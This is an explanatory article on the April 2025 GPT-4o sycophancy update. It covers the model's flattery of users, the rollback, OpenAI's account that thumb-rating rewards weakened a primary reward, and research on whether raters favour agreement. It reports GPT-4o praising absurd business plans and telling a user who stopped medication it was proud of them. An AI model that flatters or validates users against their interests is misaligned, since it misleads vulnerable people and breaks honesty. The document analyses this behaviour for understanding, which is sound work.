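# Thumb ratings and the GPT-4o sycophancy episode of April 2025

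## The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. It called a joke business plan genius and reportedly told a user who had come off medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. In the second, it partly blamed its new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the model. Users can leave these optional ratings on a reply with one click.

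### What a chatbot update changes

Engineers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of writing to predict what comes next. The model can then continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it has no settled manner and no rules for dealing with users. Post-training supplies those. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account of the episode, describes two stages of post-training. Engineers first train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses from people and other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and the training system scores each response, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

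The scores come from reward signals. One signal might track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI combines several signals, giving each a weight, and the mixture shapes how the finished model behaves. If the model is warm, that is largely because warm replies scored well on some signal, not because someone coded an instruction to be warm. Changing these weights can therefore shift the model's manner on every topic, including topics nobody considered when making the change.

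Each major update to GPT-4o involved a new round of this post-training. Teams at OpenAI typically tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result before launch. The company had released five such updates since GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT in May 2024. Users did not have to install the updates, and the model's name in the menu stayed the same even though its replies changed.

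OpenAI also has a quicker and cruder tool, the system prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the company places before every conversation, hidden from the user. Engineers can rewrite it in an evening because doing so doesn't change the trained model.

### Sycophancy, and what users saw

The fault is usually called sycophancy, which people define more or less broadly. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quoted a Stanford paper on models that "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". That definition fits a model that gives way when a user insists on a wrong sum, but it fits the April episode less well, because the merits of a business idea or a life decision are not facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI used the word more broadly, to cover validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattery.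 In the broader sense, which is more useful here, a model is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or validates a user although the facts or the user's own interests call for something else, so praise for a good essay doesn't count.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". According to the passages quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

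The April model sometimes praised plainly bad ideas. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and credited the user with having thought through production, safety and marketing. The user said it also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, reproduces much of the reply. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who objected to the flattery and was told that the objection showed "a higher level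 of self-awareness than most".

In the exchange that worried people most, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening. The chatbot answered, "I am so proud of you," and added that it honoured their journey (CNN, 2025).

These screenshots show what the model could produce, but not how often it did so. People post the funniest or most alarming replies, and several of these prompts were plainly written to bait the model. The medication reply comes from a user's own report, and OpenAI declined to comment on it when the BBC asked, as Gerken noted in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

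Better evidence about everyday use comes from Goldman, a Fortune reporter who had asked ChatGPT for ordinary feedback on ideas for an outline. The replies called the material "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman admitted enjoying the praise, at least until wondering whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. A person who is enjoying the praise may well click thumbs-up. The best evidence that the problem was general is that OpenAI withdrew the model after watching it in use for a weekend.

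### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Friday's *Model Release Notes* listed improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI did little else to publicise the update, which it expected users to find fairly subtle. It later counted the lack of publicity and the lack of detail in the release notes among its mistakes.

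Staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, while complaints increased on social media. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman acknowledged in a post that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised fixes as soon as possible, some the same day. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes most of the post.

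OpenAI's first fix, made late on Sunday night, was a new system prompt. OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a hacker had extracted the old and new versions, and Willison (2025) set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI told the model to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

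For a day or so, the system prompt seemed to be the whole explanation. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, posted that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now "found an antidote". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause, and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. Rewriting the prompt was a stopgap, because the fault lay in what the model had learned in training, and the only quick remedy for that was to replace it with a different model.

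OpenAI started rolling back the update on Monday 28 April. The full rollback took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users had the earlier model back by Tuesday, when Altman said paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

Also on Tuesday 29 April, the company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In it, the company described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison found the post "relatively thin", and it does leave the mechanism vague. Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for the model's behaviour, took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback and said of the training, "We didn't bake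 in enough nuance" (VentureBeat, 2025).

OpenAI published a fuller account on Friday 2 May. The company said that several changes, including a reward based on thumb ratings, had together made the model sycophantic. It also admitted that it had launched the update based on favourable results from a trial with users, although some of its own testers thought the model felt slightly off.

### Why OpenAI treated it as a safety matter

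Much of the early reaction was mockery, but OpenAI wrote that sycophancy can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance on the chatbot and risky behaviour. It committed to treating faults in a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI said that users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, much more than even a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. An opening compliment does little harm to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but someone about to stop a treatment or send a furious message to a relative may be looking for a second opinion. A model that approves of whatever the user says removes that check when it would be useful, even if no one intends harm.

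OpenAI wrote in its 29 April post that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI did not say in either post how many people used the withdrawn version, but it was the default, so a large share of that weekend's users must have used it. One set of training choices changed the advice in millions of conversations at the same time, whereas a human adviser who tends to flatter misleads a few clients.

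There is evidence that ChatGPT harmed people in this period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Journalists gathered these cases without a comparison group, so the cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. They also can't be attributed to the April update, which was in use for less than a week. The reporters describe conversations that ran through the spring and summer of 2025, and at least one that began in March. For most of that time, people were using the earlier model that OpenAI had restored.

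### Which version came back

In its two posts, OpenAI did not identify the restored model by date. It described the model as "an earlier version" with more balanced behaviour and as "the previous GPT‑4o version". Other sources disagree about which version it was.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company rolled back to the version released in late March. Staff called that version GG and the April model HH. According to the reporters, OpenAI went no further back because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names a model from November 2024, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but cites no source.

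OpenAI's own notes suggest that it restored the March version. The company wrote on 29 April that it had "reverted the most recent update", in the singular. The last GPT-4o entry before 25 April is dated 27 March, and the one before that 29 January, so a return to the November model would have undone three updates. The notes are not a perfect record, and OpenAI conceded that they had said too little about the April changes. The lack of an entry between 27 March and 25 April would therefore be weak evidence alone, but it is close to decisive when combined with the newspaper's account.

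The November date may have come from the way OpenAI named its models. OpenAI had released the March model to developers under a rolling label, "chatgpt-4o-latest", and had promised a dated version but not yet released it. Anyone who searched for the last dated GPT-4o before April could easily have found the November model.

So the restored model was almost certainly the March version, which was itself sycophantic. Altman's complaint on 27 April was about the last *couple* of updates, which includes March's as well as April's. A user quoted by CTV News wrote in late March that ChatGPT had gone from neutral and cold to talking "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids", and eWeek traced the whole problem to the update of 27 March. The Decoder reported that months later, in a test of how far chatbots feed a user's delusions, GPT-4o still produced lines such as "You're not paranoid.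 You're awake". That test may have used a different version of GPT-4o, so it is weaker evidence than Altman's own words.

When OpenAI called the restored model "more balanced", it was comparing it with HH, the withdrawn update. GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025, when the less validating GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The new reward based on thumb ratings arrived with the April update, so it cannot explain the flattery that people disliked in March. OpenAI did write on 29 April that it generally teaches its models with signals such as thumb ratings, but it did not say since when or in what form. For four weeks before the April rollout, users had been talking to a GPT-4o that was already sycophantic, and some of them were presumably rating its replies. Those ratings may have gone into the new reward, but neither of OpenAI's posts gives the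 dates of the ratings it used.

The episode raises the questions of what was wrong with the ratings and whether the model itself contributed to the problem. People may simply reward flattery when they rate responses, whichever model they are using. An approving chatbot may also change which people bother to rate it, or what they come to like, and so alter the ratings used to train the next version. Either explanation could be true without the other.

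## How thumb ratings became a training reward and what they displaced

Before thumbs-up clicks can change a model, OpenAI has to gather many of them, use them to build an automatic way of scoring new replies, and combine that score with the other rewards in post-training. OpenAI has described this process only in outline, but published research explains how each step can work. Simple arithmetic shows how adding one reward can shift a model from candour to flattery.

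### What a click records

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback buttons and surveyed 526 of its users in May 2023. Each user rates replies alone and can't change a rating after sending it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice that encourages them to quit their job can't withdraw the rating three months later, when their savings have run out. The rating reflects the user's reaction at the time, which fits OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

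A thumb rating is a binary label on one reply, given without seeing an alternative. A user who clicks thumbs-up under lavish praise for a poem has not rejected an honest critique, because ChatGPT never offered one. Users can add a reason, but fewer do. In the survey, 76% of respondents had clicked a thumb and 29% had written a comment.

Ratings are also rare. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's rate, but other companies' chatbots give an idea of it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant at Google, 372 users produced about 36,000 turns of conversation over nine weeks and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Users of a public Meta chatbot in 2022 rated more often, giving a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). With as many users as ChatGPT has, even a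 low rate yields plenty of data. If one in a hundred of its 500 million weekly users rated one response a week, OpenAI would collect five million ratings a week.

Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were somewhat more likely than others to leave thumb ratings. Of the 400 respondents who reported how often they left ratings, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers recruited partly on AI forums and relied on people's memories, so these figures don't carry over to ChatGPT users in general, but they suggest that habitual raters supply a large share of the clicks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that raters are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from typical ones. About three-quarters of the Claude ratings from October and November 2024 were thumbs-up.

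Thumb ratings still contain information. When crowdworkers judged messages from Meta's chatbot, they called a message "good" more often if users had liked it, and much less often if users had disliked it. OpenAI defended its use of the data on similar grounds, writing that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is probably true, but it doesn't cover thumbs-up ratings, and some users may click thumbs-down because a reply correctly called a plan a bad one.

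### From clicks to a score

During reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies that no user has rated, so engineers need a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would have rated them. For thumb ratings, the natural choice is a classifier, a program that estimates which category an input belongs to, in this case thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Each training example consists of a conversation, the reply and a label *t*, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The classifier reads the conversation and the reply and outputs *p*, its estimate of the probability of a thumbs-up. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the rated replies:

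L = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

If the classifier predicts a thumbs-up with 90% confidence, the loss is about 0.11 if the user clicked thumbs-up and about 2.30 if the user clicked thumbs-down. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses and the largest corrections.

The average loss is lowest when *p* equals the share of thumbs-up among *rated* replies of that kind. Suppose a thousand people receive similar flattering replies, ten of them leave a rating, and nine of those ten click thumbs-up. The best prediction is 0.9, whatever the other 990 thought. Engineers can instead include unrated replies. A team at Meta that trained on "love" reactions counted every reply without one as a zero, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). OpenAI hasn't said how it treated unrated replies.

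Companies also pay annotators to judge replies, and these annotators usually produce a different kind of label. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one according to set criteria. The reward model gives each reply a score, and a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

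*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers train this reward model by minimising −log σ(score of the preferred reply − score of the rejected reply). Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Because only the gap between the two scores matters in a paired comparison, anything that raises both equally has no effect on the result. A user who has just announced an engagement, for example, may be in the mood to give a thumbs-up to almost any reply. That mood doesn't affect a comparison if it benefits both replies equally, but it does affect a thumb rating. The classifier's input includes the conversation, so it can learn that engagement announcements tend to get thumbs-ups. But if ChatGPT's warmest replies mostly occur in cheerful conversations, the classifier may attribute approval to the warmth when it came from the occasion.

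A paid annotator also has less at stake than a user. A user who rates ChatGPT's verdict on a business plan often wrote the plan, while an annotator is judging what a chatbot told a stranger. An agreeable answer can still sway annotators.

### Training on the labels directly

Engineers can train the chatbot directly on thumb ratings, without a reward model. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method designed by Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only a good-or-bad label for each reply. It suits companies with many users because most of the feedback users give for free comes as single thumbs rather than comparisons between replies, as both *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) point out.

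KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For each rated reply, it calculates

r = log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the frozen copy)

so *r* is positive if training has made the reply more likely. A baseline, *z*, measures how far the new model has drifted from the frozen copy on average. KTO then gives each reply a value, *v*:

for a thumbs-up: v = λ_up × σ(β(r − z))

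for a thumbs-down: v = λ_down × σ(β(z − r))

The loss is the average of λ − v, using the λ for each reply's label. To reduce it, training must make liked replies more probable, by more than the general drift, and disliked replies less probable. The constant β sets how quickly the benefit levels off. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO, *z* is the reference point.

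The two λ settings let engineers correct for an uneven mix of ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the thumbs-up examples, in total, between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the thumbs-down examples. If three-quarters of the ratings were thumbs-up, as with Claude, each thumbs-down would need two to three times the weight of a thumbs-up.

Single labels work about as well as pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the language model Mistral-7B on just one reply per prompt, which removed all the pairing and 72% of the data. Its answers beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on the full set of pairs with a popular method called DPO. The margins of error were almost four percentage points, so the two models performed about equally, even though the first had much less data. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*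 (2026) builds on the single-label method to train models that write code.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that KTO tends to ignore examples that are very hard for the model to fit, which is useful when someone has clicked the wrong button. This offers little protection against flattery, because if many users sincerely enjoy praise and click accordingly, their ratings form a consistent pattern that a good training method will learn.

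OpenAI has not named the method it used in April 2025. But its reinforcement learning scores newly written replies, which standard KTO doesn't do, so OpenAI probably trained a reward model on the thumb ratings.

### How the weight on thumbs changes the model

In practice, engineers combine a thumb reward with others. Suppose that there are only two: the thumb reward, and what OpenAI calls its primary reward signal, the main reward that had been restraining sycophancy. The combined reward for a reply is

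r = (1 − w) r_primary + w r_thumbs

where *w* is the weight on thumbs, between 0 and 1.

Training does not simply make the model give the highest-scoring reply every time. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a model that chases reward without restraint can lose other abilities, such as writing grammatically. In the standard version that Ethayarajh and colleagues describe, training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of the drift. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, and this condition leads to

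p(reply) ∝ p0(reply) × exp(r / β)

where p0 is the reply's probability before this training. The smaller β is, the more the reward dominates. OpenAI has not published the objective it used for GPT-4o, so this is a model of how such training works in general.

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter the user. The primary reward is 0.70 for the candid reply and 0.50 for the flattering one. The thumb reward is 0.50 and 0.90, respectively. Both replies are equally likely at the start, and β is 0.05.

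| Weight on thumbs (w) | Combined reward for candour | Combined reward for flattery | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 55 to 1 for candour |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 5 to 1 for candour |
| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | even |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 2.2 to 1 for flattery |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 7.4 to 1 for flattery |

At w = 0.2, candour leads by 0.08. Dividing that by β gives 1.6, and exp(1.6) is about 5, hence the odds of 5 to 1. Flattery leads once w exceeds 1/3. As w rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of flattering replies rises from 17% to 69%, even though the primary reward still has most of the weight.

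As *w* goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the average thumb reward rises from 0.57 to 0.78, while the average primary reward falls from 0.67 to 0.56. If the primary reward is the better guide to what is good for the user, the model has become worse, but an engineer who looked only at user approval would see an increase of more than a third and welcome the change.

The weight at which the preference flips depends on how far apart each reward scores the two replies. In this example the gap is 0.20 for the primary reward and 0.40 for thumbs, so the preference flips at *w* = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40) = 1/3. If the thumb reward favoured flattery by only 0.10, it would flip at *w* = 2/3. So even if OpenAI published its reward weights, outsiders could not tell how much influence the thumb reward had without also knowing how widely its scores varied.

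Engineers can dilute the primary reward without reducing its weight. If they keep it at full weight and add the thumb reward at half weight, the thumb reward makes up a third of the total weight, so the two replies again score the same. The training recipe would show the same weight for the primary reward, but that reward would no longer decide which reply scores higher.

Changes that look harmless separately can also combine to make flattery more likely than candour. Suppose that new training data makes flattery four times as likely as candour at the start. With no thumb reward, candour still ends up nearly 14 times as likely as flattery. If instead the starting odds are equal and engineers add the thumb reward at w = 0.25, candour ends up 2.7 times as likely. If they make both changes, flattery ends up about 1.5 times as likely as candour. Engineers who tested each change separately would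 have seen a mostly candid model both times.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's account of 2 May resembles that last example, though without numbers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI cited the thumb reward as one example of what was new, and wrote that the changes together had "weakened the influence" of the primary reward signal.

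OpenAI thus described both the loss of a restraint and a push towards flattery. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift. This account gives the thumb reward a smaller role than many retellings do, because something else may have started the shift that the ratings amplified.

OpenAI hedged its account heavily. It called the account an "early assessment", wrote that the changes "may have" played a part, and introduced the claim about the primary reward with "we believe". Some caution was appropriate, since OpenAI published the post a week after completing the rollout. The account is the best guess of a company whose staff could see the training recipe, not the result of an experiment.

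OpenAI was even more cautious about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It had seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Willison, who had been very suspicious of the feature, concluded that it might be part of the problem but was not definitely the cause. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have contributed.

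Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH, the April model, and concluded that they had put too much weight in training on exchanges that users liked. This is consistent with OpenAI's post, but the reporters are much more confident and give one main cause, while the post gives several. They don't describe any test that led the teams to this conclusion. Georgetown Law notes that Joanne Jang's remark about not baking in enough nuance also concerned the use of user feedback.

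These accounts agree that training gave too much weight to user approval. They all come from people at one company, who may well have been repeating one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own training, and its staff knew far more about the process than anyone outside the company.

### Whether the thumb data was new

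OpenAI's two posts seem inconsistent about when it began training on thumb ratings. In the first, OpenAI described the ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, as if this were routine. In the second, it wrote that the April update had introduced "an additional reward signal" based on them. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

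Both posts can be accurate, because ratings can influence training without having a reward of their own. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI had already used ChatGPT users' feedback on false statements, along with labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts. That feedback helped to identify errors, whereas the April reward probably made the user's approval a goal in itself. The word "additional" could also mean that OpenAI already had a reward based on thumbs and added a second one.

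Later reporting revealed that OpenAI had relied on users' preferences for much longer than the posts suggested. For the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (reposted by Low in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, 2025), Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) spoke to people who had worked on GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on users' choices. Staff called this approach LUPO ("local user preference optimization"). One of the people interviewed described a reward model in everyday language, saying that once a model has been taught to share users' preferences, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

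The approach made GPT-4o popular without making it noticeably more capable. Versions trained heavily on user signals before the model's release improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, according to the same report. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a republished Journal article from early 2026, also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o updates on these comparisons.

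Unlike with a thumb rating, a user's tendency to approve of everything does not affect the result when they choose between two replies to the same prompt. But they may still prefer the reply that flatters them. LUPO could therefore have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery before OpenAI added the thumb reward, and it is a plausible explanation for the sycophancy that users noticed in March.

LUPO also complicates OpenAI's account of what went wrong in April. OpenAI has never revealed what made up its primary reward signal. If it included the side-by-side choices, the signal that restrained sycophancy was partly a measure of what users liked. The invented example, in which the primary reward simply favours candour, would then be oversimplified, and the thumb reward might have added to an existing pressure towards sycophancy.

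The Journal report blames GPT-4o's sycophancy on OpenAI's reliance on user feedback, but it doesn't distinguish thumb ratings from side-by-side choices. Neither do Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who refer only to exchanges that users "liked". The claim that thumb ratings in particular contributed to the April update therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's post of 2 May. The broader claim that training gave too much weight to user approval has better support.

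### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published the weight it gave the thumb reward, or the weights of the other rewards before and after the update. It hasn't said how many ratings it used, when it collected them, which models' replies users were rating, or whether it corrected for the kinds of users who leave ratings.

The most useful missing evidence is an ablation, in which engineers retrain a model without one of the changes and keep everything else the same. If GPT-4o without the thumb reward had been no more sycophantic than the March version, that reward would have been necessary for the April change. If it had still been as sycophantic as the April version, the other changes would have been mainly responsible. OpenAI believes that the changes acted in combination, so removing them one at a time might not be enough. Engineers might need to test combinations of the three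 changes, of which there are eight, including none and all three.

OpenAI may already have some of these models. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes. OpenAI wrote that it often tests changes separately before combining them. Its launch process did not include a sycophancy test at the time, but it could have run one on the saved versions later. If it did, it has not published the results.

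Lawyers may obtain more evidence than researchers have. By early 2026, a California judge had ordered that 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT be consolidated, To Vima reports. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could include the reward weights or comparisons between versions of the model, but none of the reporting on either case describes such evidence. Outsiders can't yet check what the thumb reward did to GPT-4o, though they can check the assumption behind OpenAI's explanation, that people tend to rate agreeable replies more highly than candid ones.

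## Whether users rate agreement higher than candour

OpenAI's claim that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" is hard to dispute, because a single case would make it true. It helps to explain GPT-4o's sycophancy only if people favour agreement often enough for a reward model to learn the pattern, and if they still favour it when the user is wrong. Most research on this uses comparisons between replies rather than thumb ratings, because large public datasets of comparisons exist.

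### The 2023 study behind the idea

Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that training on human judgements would teach models to please people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a piece of writing when the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped a correct answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The companies had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers then examined some of that feedback for evidence that it encouraged this behaviour.

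They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

P(crowdworker prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight given to that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of its training data. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%, so the 23 features captured roughly as much information about the choices as the large model did.

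Other things being equal, crowdworkers were more likely to choose the reply that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies. The paper's findings are much too weak to prove that users prefer flattery to truth, though some people cite it as proof.

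Sharma and colleagues also compared flattering and truthful replies to 266 common misconceptions. They had a model write persuasive replies that agreed with each misconception, and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers generally preferred a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

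The crowdworkers in this experiment did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. The experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them, not whether people enjoy hearing that they are right.

Using the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to fit the user's stated guess or repeat the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor feedback to their tastes. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the preference model cannot have been its only cause.

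### Meta's audit of three datasets

The 2023 regression controlled for truthfulness, but it did not show whether crowdworkers liked agreement more when the user was right. That is the main question of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta. The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim, which left 41,783 graded instances.

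HH-RLHF supplied 18,060 of them, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena) supplied 12,759, and Community Alignment supplied the remaining 10,964. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four replies. The researchers split each of these choices into pairs, which gave 32,891 comparisons.

A language model scored every reply from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, invalid, contested or something else. The agreeability gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

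| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement in the first two datasets is real but not overwhelming.

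Much of the agreement was also deserved. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was +14.5% in HH-RLHF, +14.2% in Chatbot Arena and +4.1% in Community Alignment. People also disliked replies that wrongly contradicted a user. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the losing reply did this, compared with 2.2% where only the winning reply did.

The datasets diverge when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. In one example the researchers used to check their grader, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for months plans to open several accounts and wreck the landlord's ratings with fake reviews. For invalid claims about such matters, the gap was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

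The Chatbot Arena figure is the most striking in the study, but it may be imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported only categories with more than 100 comparisons. If a category were near that minimum and half its pairs were tied, the margin of error would be about 13 points, which would still leave the gap clearly above zero.

The researchers also counted how often a reply agreed when it should have corrected or questioned the user. Preferred replies did so only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers argue that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter.

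Those small differences are less reassuring than they look, because in more than 80% of pairs either both replies wrongly agreed or neither did, so the annotator could not choose between a reply that wrongly agreed and one that did not. A reward model learns about wrongful agreement mainly from the remaining pairs. In those, people chose the reply that wrongly agreed 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These are raw proportions, and the winning replies may have been longer or better written. Still, they are close to the figures for agreement in general, so there is little sign that people became much more discerning when agreement was a mistake.

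The measurements depend on the grader, which matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test replies. When the team repeated the analysis using two other language models as graders, the gap stayed positive in all three datasets. But any two graders gave the same answer about which reply, if either, was more agreeable in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The direction of the gap is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. The team did not train a model on the three datasets, so the study doesn't show how sycophantic such a model would become.

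### Who is asked, and how

Chatbot Arena voters are real users who pick whichever answer they like. HH-RLHF crowdworkers act as users and pick the more helpful reply. Community Alignment's annotators work on a project designed to study differences in values, which may encourage them to evaluate replies carefully rather than pick the one they enjoy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that ratings will favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. A user who believes something false is likely to choose the reply that fits the belief, whereas an independent annotator may not share that belief. Annotators can also choose a supportive reply out of sympathy, so independent rating would reduce the bias without removing it.

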